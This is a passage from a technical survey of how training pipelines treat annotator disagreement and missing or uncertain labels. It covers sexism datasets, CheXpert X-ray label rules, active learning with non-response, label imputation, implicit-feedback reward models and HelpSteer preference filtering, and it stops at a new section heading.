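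The minority rule changed far more labels than the 2.9-point rise in the sexist share suggests. Annotators were unanimous on 66 per cent of the posts, and the rule reversed the majority's label on the other 34 per cent. About 18 per cent of all posts must have changed to "sexist" and about 16 per cent to "not sexist", so roughly half of the posts that the majority had called sexist lost that label. A rule that labelled a post sexist whenever any annotator did would have given that label to about 50 per cent of posts. The minority rule instead uses the outvoted label, whether it was stricter or more lenient than the majority's. Such labels are hard to learn, and F1 fell from about 83 to 68 per cent. The extra "sexist" predictions may partly reflect that difficulty.

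The other dataset, EDOS, sorts sexist posts into 11 kinds and also has an expert's label. Pandya and colleagues considered five of these harder to spot, including backhanded compliments and condescending advice. These five kinds made up 26.1 per cent of the minority labels, 12.0 per cent of the expert's labels and 10.9 per cent of the majority labels. Training could make such classes even rarer in a model's predictions. Condescending advice made up 3.3 per cent of the majority labels, but both encoders trained on those labels predicted it for only 0.15 per cent of posts. A soft label would at least have kept some weight on such a class whenever one annotator chose it.

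Some minority answers do not deserve that weight. An expert checked 100 disputed posts from each dataset and judged the minority's answer defensible in 69 per cent of cases in one dataset and 76 per cent in the other. In EDOS, many of these disputes arose because a post fitted several categories and the form allowed only one. Letting annotators choose several categories would remove that kind of disagreement before anyone combined the labels.

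### Labelled examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from labelled examples in its prompt, without further training. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models’ Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2025) used this to test whether combined labels are harder to follow than one person's. They put the same 45 texts in the same order in each prompt and changed only the labels, which came either from a single annotator or from the combined answers. They scored the model's answers on new texts against labels from the same source.

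The tasks were to identify emotions and moral concerns in Reddit posts. The six models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini, are now old. The combined labels usually ranked near the bottom, at the 22nd percentile of all the sets of labels on average.

Chochlakis and colleagues argue that combined labels can be inconsistent in a way that one person's labels are not. If Ada, Dan and Eve judge one accent joke, the majority calls it offensive. If Ada, Ben and Cleo judge the next, the majority calls it acceptable. The labels differ because the panels did, and nothing in the text explains the difference. By contrast, one annotator in the study marked "authority" almost every time a post mentioned an authority figure. With that annotator's labels in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's F1 for "authority" rose from 0.23 to 0.40.

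Annotators who often disagreed with the combined labels tended to be easier for the models to follow. This held in 17 of 24 comparisons, but only six were statistically significant, and one significant result went the other way. The test sets had between 71 and 100 texts, and the evidence is correlational. Some annotators may simply have labeled texts in ways similar to the models. A small trained classifier beat every prompted model on the combined labels, so those labels contain patterns that can be learned from enough examples.

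### Predicting what each annotator will say

The Learning with Disagreements contest directly tests whether systems can predict individual annotators' answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, which drew entries from 15 teams and used four datasets, on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and natural language inference. The two tasks were to predict the share of annotators who chose each answer and to predict each annotator's own answer.

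The organisers replaced cross-entropy, which earlier editions had used, because it can behave counterintuitively. For instance, it becomes infinite if a system gives a probability of 0 to an answer that somebody chose. They used Manhattan distance for irony and inference, and Wasserstein distance for the rating scales. Wasserstein distance measures how far votes would have to move along the scale to turn the prediction into the real distribution. Suppose four people rate a reply's sarcasm as 1, 1, 2 and 3 out of 6. The Wasserstein distance is 0.75 for a prediction of a unanimous 2 and 4.25 for a unanimous 6. Manhattan distance would also be lower for the first prediction, but it would be the same for a unanimous 5 as for a unanimous 6.

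For individual answers, the organisers measured either the share of wrong predictions or the average distance between the predicted and right ratings, as a fraction of the scale.

| Dataset | Annotators | Error of the best system | Error when always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Inference | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |

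On irony, only the winning system did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, and it still got 29 per cent of individual answers wrong. The organisers suspect that the large number of annotators made the task harder, since each contributed fewer than 200 labels on average. The results for inference and paraphrases look far better, but for those tasks the same four people judged all 500 items and explained every answer. The leading systems used those explanations, which can come close to stating the label.

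The three teams that predicted vote shares best all predicted each annotator's answer first and then added up the predictions. This suggests annotator-level labels can help even projects that only need the overall distribution. Examples of an annotator's earlier answers helped the winning system a great deal, but demographic details such as age and gender made almost no difference to it. Some smaller systems did improve when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

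Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest did not test predictions for new people, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. A deployed content filter mostly serves people who never labelled anything for it, so it has no answers from which to learn their views.

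## Training experiments that change how missing and uncertain labels are treated

Some experiments keep annotators' answers fixed and vary how training treats missing or uncertain labels, whereas experiments with majority votes, soft labels and per-annotator models vary how to combine the answers. The best known experiment on missing or uncertain labels comes from medicine, where a radiologist may call a condition possible or not mention it at all.

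### Uncertain labels on chest X-rays

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, released 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Nobody labelled the training images by hand. Instead, a program searched the summary of each radiologist's report for 14 observations and gave each one a label:

- positive, if the radiologist affirmed it at least once
- uncertain, if the radiologist never affirmed it but mentioned it with a hedge such as "may represent"
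- negative, if every mention ruled it out
- blank, if there was no mention.

The uncertain label covers vague wording as well as doubtful diagnoses. "Heart size is stable", for example, could describe a normal heart or an enlarged one.

For some conditions, uncertain labels outnumber positive ones. Consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, was labelled uncertain in 12.78 per cent of training studies and positive in 6.78 per cent. (A study is one examination, which may include several images.) Counting the uncertain labels as positive would almost triple the number of positive examples, and about two thirds of the positives would then come from hedged reports.

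Irvin and colleagues trained the same kind of network with five different rules:

1. U-Ignore leaves uncertain labels out of the loss. The image still counts towards the loss for any observation with a definite label.
2. U-Zeros changes every uncertain label to negative.
3. U-Ones changes every uncertain label to positive.
4. U-SelfTrained first trains a model with U-Ignore, then replaces each uncertain label with that model's predicted probability. This is a form of imputation.
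5. U-MultiClass makes "uncertain" a third class. At test time, the score for a condition is p₁ / (p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of "positive" and "negative".

The validation set had 200 studies. Three radiologists examined the images themselves, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. The scores below are AUROCs, the chance that a randomly chosen study with the condition gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen study without it.

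| Condition | Positive / uncertain in training | U-Ignore | U-Zeros | U-Ones | U-SelfTrained | U-MultiClass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 15.6% / 15.7% | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 12.3% / 3.5% | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation | 6.8% / 12.8% | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 26.1% / 6.2% | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
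| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 40.3% / 5.0% | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

U-Ones had the highest score for atelectasis and the lowest for consolidation. Irvin and colleagues trace this to a common phrase in the reports, "atelectasis versus consolidation", which made the program mark both conditions as uncertain. Radiologists who looked at the images often found atelectasis but no consolidation. An uncertain label therefore tended to mean "probably yes" for atelectasis and "probably no" for consolidation, so no single replacement could suit both.

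For cardiomegaly, many uncertain labels described borderline cases, such as a slightly enlarged heart. Ignoring these labels removes the examples closest to the boundary, much as dropping items without a majority does. Treating "uncertain" as a third class keeps those images in training without labeling them positive or negative.

The evidence for particular rules is weaker than the table suggests. The gap between the best and worst rule was statistically significant only for atelectasis and cardiomegaly. The paper's discussion describes U-Zeros as the best rule for consolidation, although three other rules scored slightly higher.

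AUROC also depends only on the order of the predictions. If U-Ones raised every probability without changing that order, the score would stay the same, but the findings would look more likely to a doctor reading the probabilities. The radiologists could answer "uncertain likely" or "uncertain unlikely", but Irvin and colleagues converted these answers to "present" and "absent" before taking the vote. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model recognises cases on which experts were unsure.

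### Conditions that the radiologist did not mention

Researchers must also decide how to treat blank labels. In the published counts for *CheXpert*, the positive, uncertain and negative labels add up to 100 per cent for every observation, so the negatives must include the blanks.

Sedova, Zellinger and Roth (2023), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Adaptive Gradient-Based Outlier Removal*, made the same choice, reasoning that no report covers every condition and that if a radiologist doesn't mention one, the image probably shows no sign of it. They also changed uncertain labels to positive for all 12 conditions they studied, saying that U-Ones had performed best for most of them. In the scores above, U-Ones was best for two of the five conditions and worst for consolidation.

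Treating an unmentioned condition as absent is more defensible here than it would be for an item an annotator skipped. A radiologist who sees nothing wrong has less reason to mention a condition, so these labels are missing not at random but mostly where the condition is absent. Deleting the blanks would make most conditions look far more common than they are.

The assumption that unmentioned findings are absent still fails sometimes. *Boosting the rule-out accuracy of deep disease detection using class weight modifiers* (2019) found an abnormality in 6 per cent of 150 random X-rays that a similar program had labelled normal or without findings. To address this, it changed how much weight unmentioned findings carried in the loss, which improved the detection of negative cases in two networks. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, notes that radiologists often leave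 negative findings unstated, which makes labels taken from their reports inconsistent.

Researchers still often treat uncertain labels the same way for every condition. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) changes them all to negative and describes a fixed policy as common practice. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) changes them to positive for its main results and to negative for a separate analysis, and treats the two as different targets. That seems right, because one model learns to predict whether a radiologist would call a condition at least possible, and the other whether the radiologist would say it is present.

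### Higher accuracy, less doubt

Manzo and Ive (2025), in *Hesitation is defeat?*, re-examined the rules for uncertain labels, but tested whether a model's own uncertainty matched the doubt in the reports. They studied only the edema labels, and their model, BERT, took the text of the reports as input rather than the images. The *CheXpert* program had labelled about 64,000 training reports for edema, 20 per cent of them as uncertain.

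They compared U-Ones and U-Zeros with a new rule, U-Random, which changes each uncertain label to positive or negative by a coin toss. To measure the model's uncertainty, they made ten predictions for each report with random parts of the network switched off, averaged them to get a probability p, and calculated the entropy

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is highest when p is 0.5. They then correlated H with whether the program had marked the report as uncertain.

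| Rule | Accuracy | Correlation between the model's uncertainty and the "uncertain" label |
|---|---|---|
| U-Ones | 98.2% | 0.03 |
| U-Zeros | 96.8% | 0.02 |
| U-Random | 88.7% | 0.85 |

The uncertainty was preserved best under the least accurate rule and almost entirely lost under the most accurate one. Manzo and Ive chose U-Random for their final model.

The accuracy column is misleading, however, because each model is scored on labels produced by its own rule. Under U-Random, a fifth of those labels are random, and no model can be expected to predict more than half of them correctly. Even a perfect model would therefore score only about 90 per cent, so 88.7 is close to the limit.

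The high correlation also follows almost directly from the design. Coin tosses act on average like a soft label of 0.5, so they push the model's predictions on hedged reports towards 0.5, where entropy is highest. Using a soft label of 0.5 would do the same without adding random errors to the labels.

Since BERT read the same text as the labelling program, it mostly had to learn which phrases count as hedges. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that read X-rays, and the program's labels are only a rough guide to what radiologists thought. Some reports described a heart of "borderline" size and no edema, and another labelling program marked them as uncertain, presumably because of the word "borderline". But the results do show how completely a consistent yes-or-no rule can remove expressed doubt, and that a conventional accuracy score can rise when it does.

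### Requests that nobody answers

The radiology experiments start from a fixed dataset. In active learning, the model's predictions help determine which items are labelled. Training starts with a few labelled items. Annotators then label the items expected to improve the model most, often those on which its predictions are least certain. The model is trained again with the new labels, and the process repeats.

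Most active learning methods assume that every label request gets an answer. *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (Robinson, Tax and colleagues, 2023) separates two kinds of damage that unanswered requests cause. The volume effect is the loss of labels, which leaves the model less to learn from. The imbalance effect is a change in the mix of labelled items. Answers missing completely at random cause only the volume effect, but both effects occur when people tend not to answer the items that the model most needs.

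The imbalance can then reinforce itself. Suppose a content filter was trained on few graphic comments, so its predictions for them are uncertain. The labeling system selects ten of them for that reason, and the annotators skip them all. The filter's predictions for graphic comments stay just as uncertain, so the system selects more of them in the next round. Any labels the annotators do provide make the predictions for other comments more certain, which moves the graphic ones further up the list to be labeled. A skip loses one label in an ordinary project, but here it can also waste the next request.

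The consumer complaints suggest that this could happen with paid annotators, because they skipped most often on the complaints that a classifier found hardest.

Robinson and colleagues simulated non-response to label requests with four artificial datasets. Each model started with two labelled items and requested ten labels in each of 50 rounds. On average, 30 per cent of items would have received an answer if requested. Non-response was random in one version. In the other, it depended on where an item lay, and items in one region had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an answer. Sending all ten requests to that region would produce one label every 100 rounds, on average.

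When answers were missing at random, the models learned more slowly but kept improving. When the chance of an answer depended on the region, some models stopped improving and others got worse as they collected more labels. The gap between the two versions closed as the chance of an answer in the low-response region rose towards 30 per cent, with the overall response rate held constant. Since the number of answers was the same and only their distribution differed, this supports distinguishing the effect of having fewer answers from the effect of where they are missing.

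Their correction ranks items by

expected utility = informativeness × estimated chance of an answer.

An item with an informativeness of 0.9 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an answer scores 0.0009. One with an informativeness of 0.2 and a 90 per cent chance scores 0.18, so the method selects it first. To avoid giving up too early on items whose response rate is poorly known, the method uses the 95th percentile of the estimated chance instead of the average.

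In three of the four datasets, the correction clearly helped both models that chose items by the disagreement among several predictors and models that chose items at random. It helped models that chose the items they were least certain about less, but that strategy performed worse than random choice on these datasets.

On the fourth dataset, the correction made results worse. The items formed a U lying on its side, and labels were available mainly for those on the right. A straight boundary that fitted the right side well was wrong for the rest. When Robinson and colleagues trained models on 6,000 labelled items from increasingly narrow strips of the right side, the boundary rotated until it misclassified one whole arm of the U, and was finally reversed. More labels from the same side could not have fixed this. With the correction, a model at first requested labels almost entirely on the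 right side, and requested them where labels were mostly missing only once it had little left to learn elsewhere.

The test on real data used records of 1.1 million users of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The model had to predict whether someone who clicked on a product would buy it. If a user saw the product and did not click, there was no label, which counted as a non-response. Over 25 rounds of 5,000 requests, the correction raised the AUROC by up to 10 per cent compared with uncorrected active learning. Returning unanswered items to the pool for another try made very little difference.

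The gain shrank as the click predictions became less accurate. Robinson and colleagues simulated these predictions by randomly reversing some of the actual clicks, but a real shop would have to predict clicks without seeing them first. The researchers also left out non-response that depends on something the model cannot observe.

The correction has another drawback on contested material. If annotators avoid graphic comments, the correction makes the filter request labels for milder ones. The budget then buys more labels, but the filter may learn almost nothing about the comments that people found hardest to judge.

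### Answers that annotators never gave

A project can predict missing answers instead of requesting more. In *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) predicted how each annotator would label every text they had not labelled, using six datasets on subjects such as hate speech, politeness and social norms. Nearly all the missing answers were missing because projects had given each text to only a few annotators. One dataset had 304 annotators but only about three answers per text, so around 99 per cent of the answers in the completed dataset were predictions.

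Two of their three methods came from recommendation systems. The better of the two, neural collaborative filtering, represents each annotator and each text as a short list of numbers and predicts an answer from the two lists. It doesn't take the text's wording as input, so all its information about a text comes from the few people who judged it. The third method, the per-annotator model of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, does use the wording.

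In all six datasets, the answers to each text varied less on average after collaborative filtering had filled in the missing ones. One likely reason is that the researchers tuned the method to minimise squared error, which favours predictions near the middle. If an annotator is equally likely to answer 0 or 2, predicting 1 minimises the expected squared error, even though the annotator might never answer 1. On one statement about social norms, both recommendation methods greatly overestimated how many people would choose the middle option, "controversial".

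Agreement with the majority did not always increase when variance fell. The share of answers that differed from the majority fell in the sentiment data but rose by 18 percentage points in the politeness data, which used a 25-point scale. On such a scale, predictions can fall on different points but still be close enough together for the variance to be low.

Lowmanstone and colleagues then trained per-annotator models on the original grids and on the grids completed by imputation, and tested both on real answers that neither the imputation nor the training had used. Imputation usually made predictions worse or left them about the same. The F1 score for predicting the majority's politeness rating fell from 0.38 to 0.22 when collaborative filtering filled the gaps, and to 0.34 when a per-annotator model filled them.

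On the Gab Hate Corpus, the overall score for individual annotators' answers fell only slightly after collaborative filtering, from 0.89 to 0.88. Splitting the posts by how much annotators had originally disagreed shows a larger loss.

| Disagreement among annotators | Posts | F1 with original answers | F1 with imputed answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20,344 | 0.965 | 0.968 |
| Medium | 814 | 0.721 | 0.654 |
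| High | 6,392 | 0.717 | 0.654 |

Imputation slightly raised scores on posts that annotators mostly agreed about and lowered them by more than six points on the others. The overall score did not show this difference because low-disagreement posts made up about three quarters of the total.

Imputed answers did better as examples in a prompt. For each dataset, Lowmanstone and colleagues took the 30 annotators with the fewest answers and asked the 2023 version of ChatGPT to predict one held-out answer from each. On five of the six datasets, a prompt with only imputed examples gave a higher F1 score than one with only the annotator's real answers. For sentiment, the score was 0.60 with imputed examples and 0.31 with real ones.

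The natural explanation is that these annotators had too few real answers to fill a prompt. But on four of those five datasets, prompts that mixed real and imputed examples did worse than prompts with only imputed ones, which is odd if the examples helped by showing what the annotator was like. Each score is also based on only 30 predictions and uses the prompt wording that worked best.

### Borrowing from similar annotators

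Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *SimLabel*, had more success with a method that fills in missing labels during training. They used videos in which annotators named the emotion a person was showing. In their new dataset, AMER2, ten annotators each labelled some of the 2,311 clips, and on average 79 per cent of each annotator's labels were missing.

Instead of skipping missing labels, as per-annotator models usually do, *SimLabel* gives the absent annotator a target borrowed from colleagues:

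1. Calculate Cohen's kappa between each pair of annotators from the clips they both labelled.
2. For a missing label, take the predictions of the models for annotators who did label the clip, and average them with more weight on those who usually agree with the absent annotator.
3. Train the absent annotator's model towards this average.
4. If the average is confident enough, enter its most likely emotion in the dataset as if the annotator had chosen it, and recalculate the kappas.

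Suppose two colleagues have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their models give "sadness" probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. The target for the absent annotator is then 65 per cent.

Filling the gaps this way raised average accuracy on AMER2 by 4 or 5 percentage points with each of three kinds of network, and the best one went from 86 to 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also deleted labels from a complete dataset of impressions of city streets. Filling the gaps beat skipping them by 4 to 6 points when 20 per cent of labels were deleted and by 6 to 8 points when 40 per cent were. The deletions were random, so these results don't show what happens when people leave out the clips they find hardest or most unpleasant.

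The source of the gains is not entirely clear either. In the earlier AMER dataset, three of the 13 annotators had labelled almost every clip, yet they gained the most. One of them had missed only 5 of 5,207 clips, but accuracy for that annotator rose from 35 to 50 per cent with one kind of network. Five borrowed labels can hardly explain that rise. The parts of the network that annotators share might explain it, but the paper does not examine this possibility.

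Step 4 could also erase disagreement. The confidence score is

max(p) × (1 − H(p) / log C),

where H(p) is the entropy of the averaged prediction and C is the number of possible labels. The best threshold was about 0.6. With eight labels, an average split 80–20 between two emotions scores 0.61, so the method enters the leading emotion as a definite answer. An average split 60–40 scores 0.41 and stays out. The added answers therefore come from clips on which similar annotators seem to agree, and adding them makes those annotators look even more similar in the next round. Zhang and colleagues describe this cycle as an advantage, and accuracy did rise. They do not report whether the predicted answers became less varied, as they did in the study by Lowmanstone and colleagues.

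### When chatbot users do nothing

Companies can also train reward models on what users do with a reply, such as copying or sharing it, rather than on ratings. This feedback is cheap and plentiful, but most replies get none. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how a reward model should treat replies that get no feedback.

They write the observed feedback as

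Y = Y\* × T,

where Y\* is 1 if the user likes the reply and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on it. A copied reply has Y = 1, so the user must have liked it. If the user doesn't copy the reply, they may have disliked it, or liked it and simply moved on.

Suppose users like 70 of 100 factual answers and 70 of 100 conversational replies. They copy 80 per cent of the factual answers they like, but only 10 per cent of the conversational replies they like. The company records 56 copied factual answers and 7 copied conversational replies. A reward model that treats uncopied answers as disliked would learn that factual answers are eight times as popular, though users like both equally.

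The proposed method, ImplicitRM, estimates two probabilities for each reply: ŷ, that the user likes it, and t̂, that the user would act on it. For a reply without feedback, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

ŷ(1 − t̂) / (1 − ŷt̂).

With the figures above, this probability is 32 per cent for an uncopied factual answer and 68 per cent for an uncopied conversational reply. Training uses these probabilities as targets, updates both estimates and repeats. This is similar to how Dawid–Skene alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators' error rates.

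The researchers took three existing datasets of explicit ratings, converted the ratings into likes and dislikes, and hid some of them to imitate silent users. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
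| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from no longer treating missing feedback as dislike, which several older methods also avoid. The advantage over the naive rule was largest when few liked replies received feedback. On UltraFeedback, R² was about 0.65 higher than under the naive rule when 10 per cent of liked replies received feedback, and 0.10 higher when 90 per cent did.

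The choice also affected chatbots trained with these reward models. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, one chatbot gave safe replies 84 per cent of the time when trained with a reward model that treated missing feedback as dislike, and 93 per cent when trained with ImplicitRM. Another language model judged which replies were safe.

These tests simulated missing feedback rather than using real users' silence. The chance of feedback depended on whether the reply was liked, and random masking then set how many liked replies received any. As described, the simulation leaves out the difference between factual answers and conversation that motivated the method. The "likes" in PKU-SafeRLHF came from ratings of the severity of harm in each reply, which may have little to do with what people copy.

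Wang and colleagues prove that their training loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities ŷ and t̂ are correct. The feedback alone can't guarantee that, because it can identify only their product, and swapping the two estimates would leave the likelihood unchanged. Learning annotators' response rates from the answers alone poses the same difficulty. A company could address it by directly asking a random sample of users whether they liked a reply, as the LaunchCast researchers did with songs, although some of those users would not answer either.

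## Studies of reward models and automated judges

Unlike users who say nothing, annotators paid to compare chatbot replies give explicit answers, but reward-model projects often delete some of those answers and merge the rest. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of this process. Its dataset adds direct comparisons to the ratings in HelpSteer2. In October 2024, a reward model trained on both ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench, a public benchmark.

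### How HelpSteer2-Preference picks a winner

Three to five annotators read a prompt and two replies, then choose one of seven options. Six of these run from −3 (reply 1 is much better) to 3 (reply 2 is much better), and the last is "neither response is valid". There is no option for a tie, because the project wanted to discourage fence-sitting and make annotators look harder for small differences. It then processes the answers as follows:

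1. Delete skips and "neither valid" answers. Fewer than a tenth of pairs end up with under three usable answers.
2. Keep the three answers closest to one another.
3. Remove the pair if the highest and lowest of those three differ by more than 2, which happens for 10 per cent of pairs.
4. Average the three answers and round to the nearest whole number.
5. Remove the pair if the result is 0, which happens for 22 per cent of the pairs that remain.

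Suppose that four annotators judge each of two pairs.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Answers kept | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | Reply 2 wins, with strength 2 |
| Pair 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1, 1, −1 | 0.33 | Removed |

The rules can record a strong disagreement as a clear win and discard a mild one. On pair 1, Dan thought reply 1 was much better, but the label is the same as if he had never answered. If Eve had also judged the pair and agreed with Dan, the vote would have been three to two and the label would still be 2. The average of all five answers would have been 0.2, so a project that used averages would have removed the pair. On pair 2, the annotators split two to two, and the rules discard the pair even though most of them had only slight preferences.

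They also guarantee that the answers behind each remaining label all favour the same reply. Three answers within 2 points of each other can favour different replies only if each is 1 or −1. Their average is then 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to 0, so the label is removed. A soft label calculated from the kept answers would therefore always be 0 or 1.

Agreement therefore rose, as expected. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw answers, 0.843 after the first removals and 0.878 after the pairs with a result of 0 were also removed. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs, and the published percentages imply that it started with about 10,100, so roughly three in ten were removed.

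The project removed pairs with a wide spread because it could not confidently estimate the true preference. It also removed pairs averaging near zero because low-confidence preferences "may introduce noise" into training. Removing these pairs avoids naming a winner arbitrarily, but a soft label of 0.5 would also avoid that while keeping the pair. The paper's main comparison of reward models uses only filtered data, so it doesn't test whether filtering helped.

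Removing a dissenter can also give a pair more influence. One loss the project tested multiplies each pair's usual Bradley–Terry loss by m, the strength of the preference. Averaging all four answers to pair 1 would give m = 1, but without Dan's answer m is 2, so the pair counts twice as much. This loss raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. But each RewardBench item has one correct choice, so the score doesn't measure whether a model recognises that people disagree.

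### What later releases kept

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected a dataset more than four times as large for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. They again kept the three closest answers and removed pairs where those answers differed by more than 2, reasoning that the task was probably too subjective or that annotators had missed something important.

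The later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, treats invalid replies more strictly than *HelpSteer2-Preference*. If four annotators prefer reply 2 and a fifth finds both replies useless, *HelpSteer2-Preference* deletes only the fifth annotator's answer, whereas *HelpSteer3-Preference* deletes the pair. The later dataset publishes pairs whose preference ratings average to 0 but doesn't train its reward models on them.

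*RLBFF* (2025) turns the written feedback in HelpSteer3 into principles that a reply either meets or fails. It removed the 13.8 per cent of principles that a reply only "partially" met, which discarded usable answers because they did not fit the yes-or-no format. All its filters together reduced the original 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Some of those removed were errors, such as principles with no support in the feedback, so the reduction does not measure how much opinion was lost.

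HelpSteer2 also has no annotator IDs, which makes it hard to model individual annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses an answer's position in the list of answers for each pair as a substitute. It finds systematic differences between positions, but the first answer may come from a different person in each pair, so the method can't track one person's views across pairs.

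### Why annotators prefer different replies

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) used the answers that had been filtered out of HelpSteer2, a dataset that several of the researchers had helped build. It also used MultiPref, in which four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies and could call a tie.

A pair counted as disputed if annotators favoured different replies and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 per cent of pairs were disputed, compared with 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, where preferences were inferred from the difference between each annotator's two helpfulness ratings. Annotators had strong preferences in both directions in 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

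Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and identified ten sources of disagreement. A pair could have more than one.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
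| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot claims it can do | 4% | 4% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. The table partly supports this, but they inferred the reasons for disagreement from the replies and did not ask the annotators. When three of the researchers labelled the same 50 examples from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6. A difference in length may explain why two annotators disagreed, but it does not show that either would make the same choice a week later. Unstable preferences are a particular risk for format and style.

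### Reward gaps on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models favor one reply less strongly when people disagree. They trained models based on Llama 3 and evaluated them on 500 new pairs of replies from each dataset. For Bradley–Terry models, they measured the predicted probability that the higher-scoring reply would be preferred. For models trained to predict ratings from 1 to 5, they measured the difference between the two replies' predicted ratings.

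For a rating model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the average gaps were:

| Kind of pair | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 0.86 |
| Disputed | 1.22 |
| Disputed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The paper describes the gaps on disputed pairs as similar to those on agreed pairs. This slightly overstates the similarity for this model, whose average gap on disputed pairs is about halfway between the gaps for agreed pairs and for ties. But the gap was larger on the most strongly disputed pairs, where a smaller gap would be better.

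Training on every annotator's vote did not solve the problem. On MultiPref, it made the Bradley–Terry model less decisive on agreed pairs as well as disputed ones. On agreed pairs, the model's average probability for the higher-scoring reply fell from 79 to 67 per cent. In theory, keeping all the votes gives an evenly divided pair a score gap near zero, but the reward model has to recognise from the text that a new pair will divide people. If it can't, it learns roughly the same average for disputed and undisputed pairs.

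Another test measured how well a small gap identified pairs on which annotators had strong, opposing preferences. The Bradley–Terry models had AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.48 when trained on majority labels, and 0.44 and 0.49 when trained on every vote, all slightly worse than guessing. Two much larger reward models, among the best in 2024, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. Indifference also produces small gaps, which is another reason they are a poor signal of dispute.

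### Rewards with a mean and a spread

Zhang and colleagues' alternative models predict a distribution of rewards for each reply. One of them gives each reply a mean and a standard deviation, as in the earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, but also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference. It treats the difference between two rewards as a normal distribution and divides it into ranges:

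- between −0.5 and 0.5, the annotator calls a tie
- from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction, the annotator slightly prefers one reply
- beyond 1.5, the annotator strongly prefers one.

Training matches the probability of each range of reward differences to the share of annotators who gave the corresponding answer. Suppose two replies have the same mean reward. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90 per cent of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13 per cent ties and 62 per cent strong preferences, split equally between the two replies. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would give a reward gap of 0 in both cases.

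The other alternative predicts how many annotators will give a reply each rating from 1 to 5. It treats a reply as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Finding disputes, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Finding disputes, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
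| Mean and spread, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, new method | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The new method predicted individual annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary models did, and it identified more of the cases where annotators disagreed. It needed a way to represent disagreement, as well as ties and preference strengths to learn it from. Keeping every vote was not enough, since the Bradley–Terry model also had every vote.

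But 0.58 to 0.65 is still far from reliable. The comparison also slightly favours the mean-and-spread models, because the researchers tuned the spread's weight on 500 other examples, whereas the ordinary models used only their reward gap.

### Newer reward models

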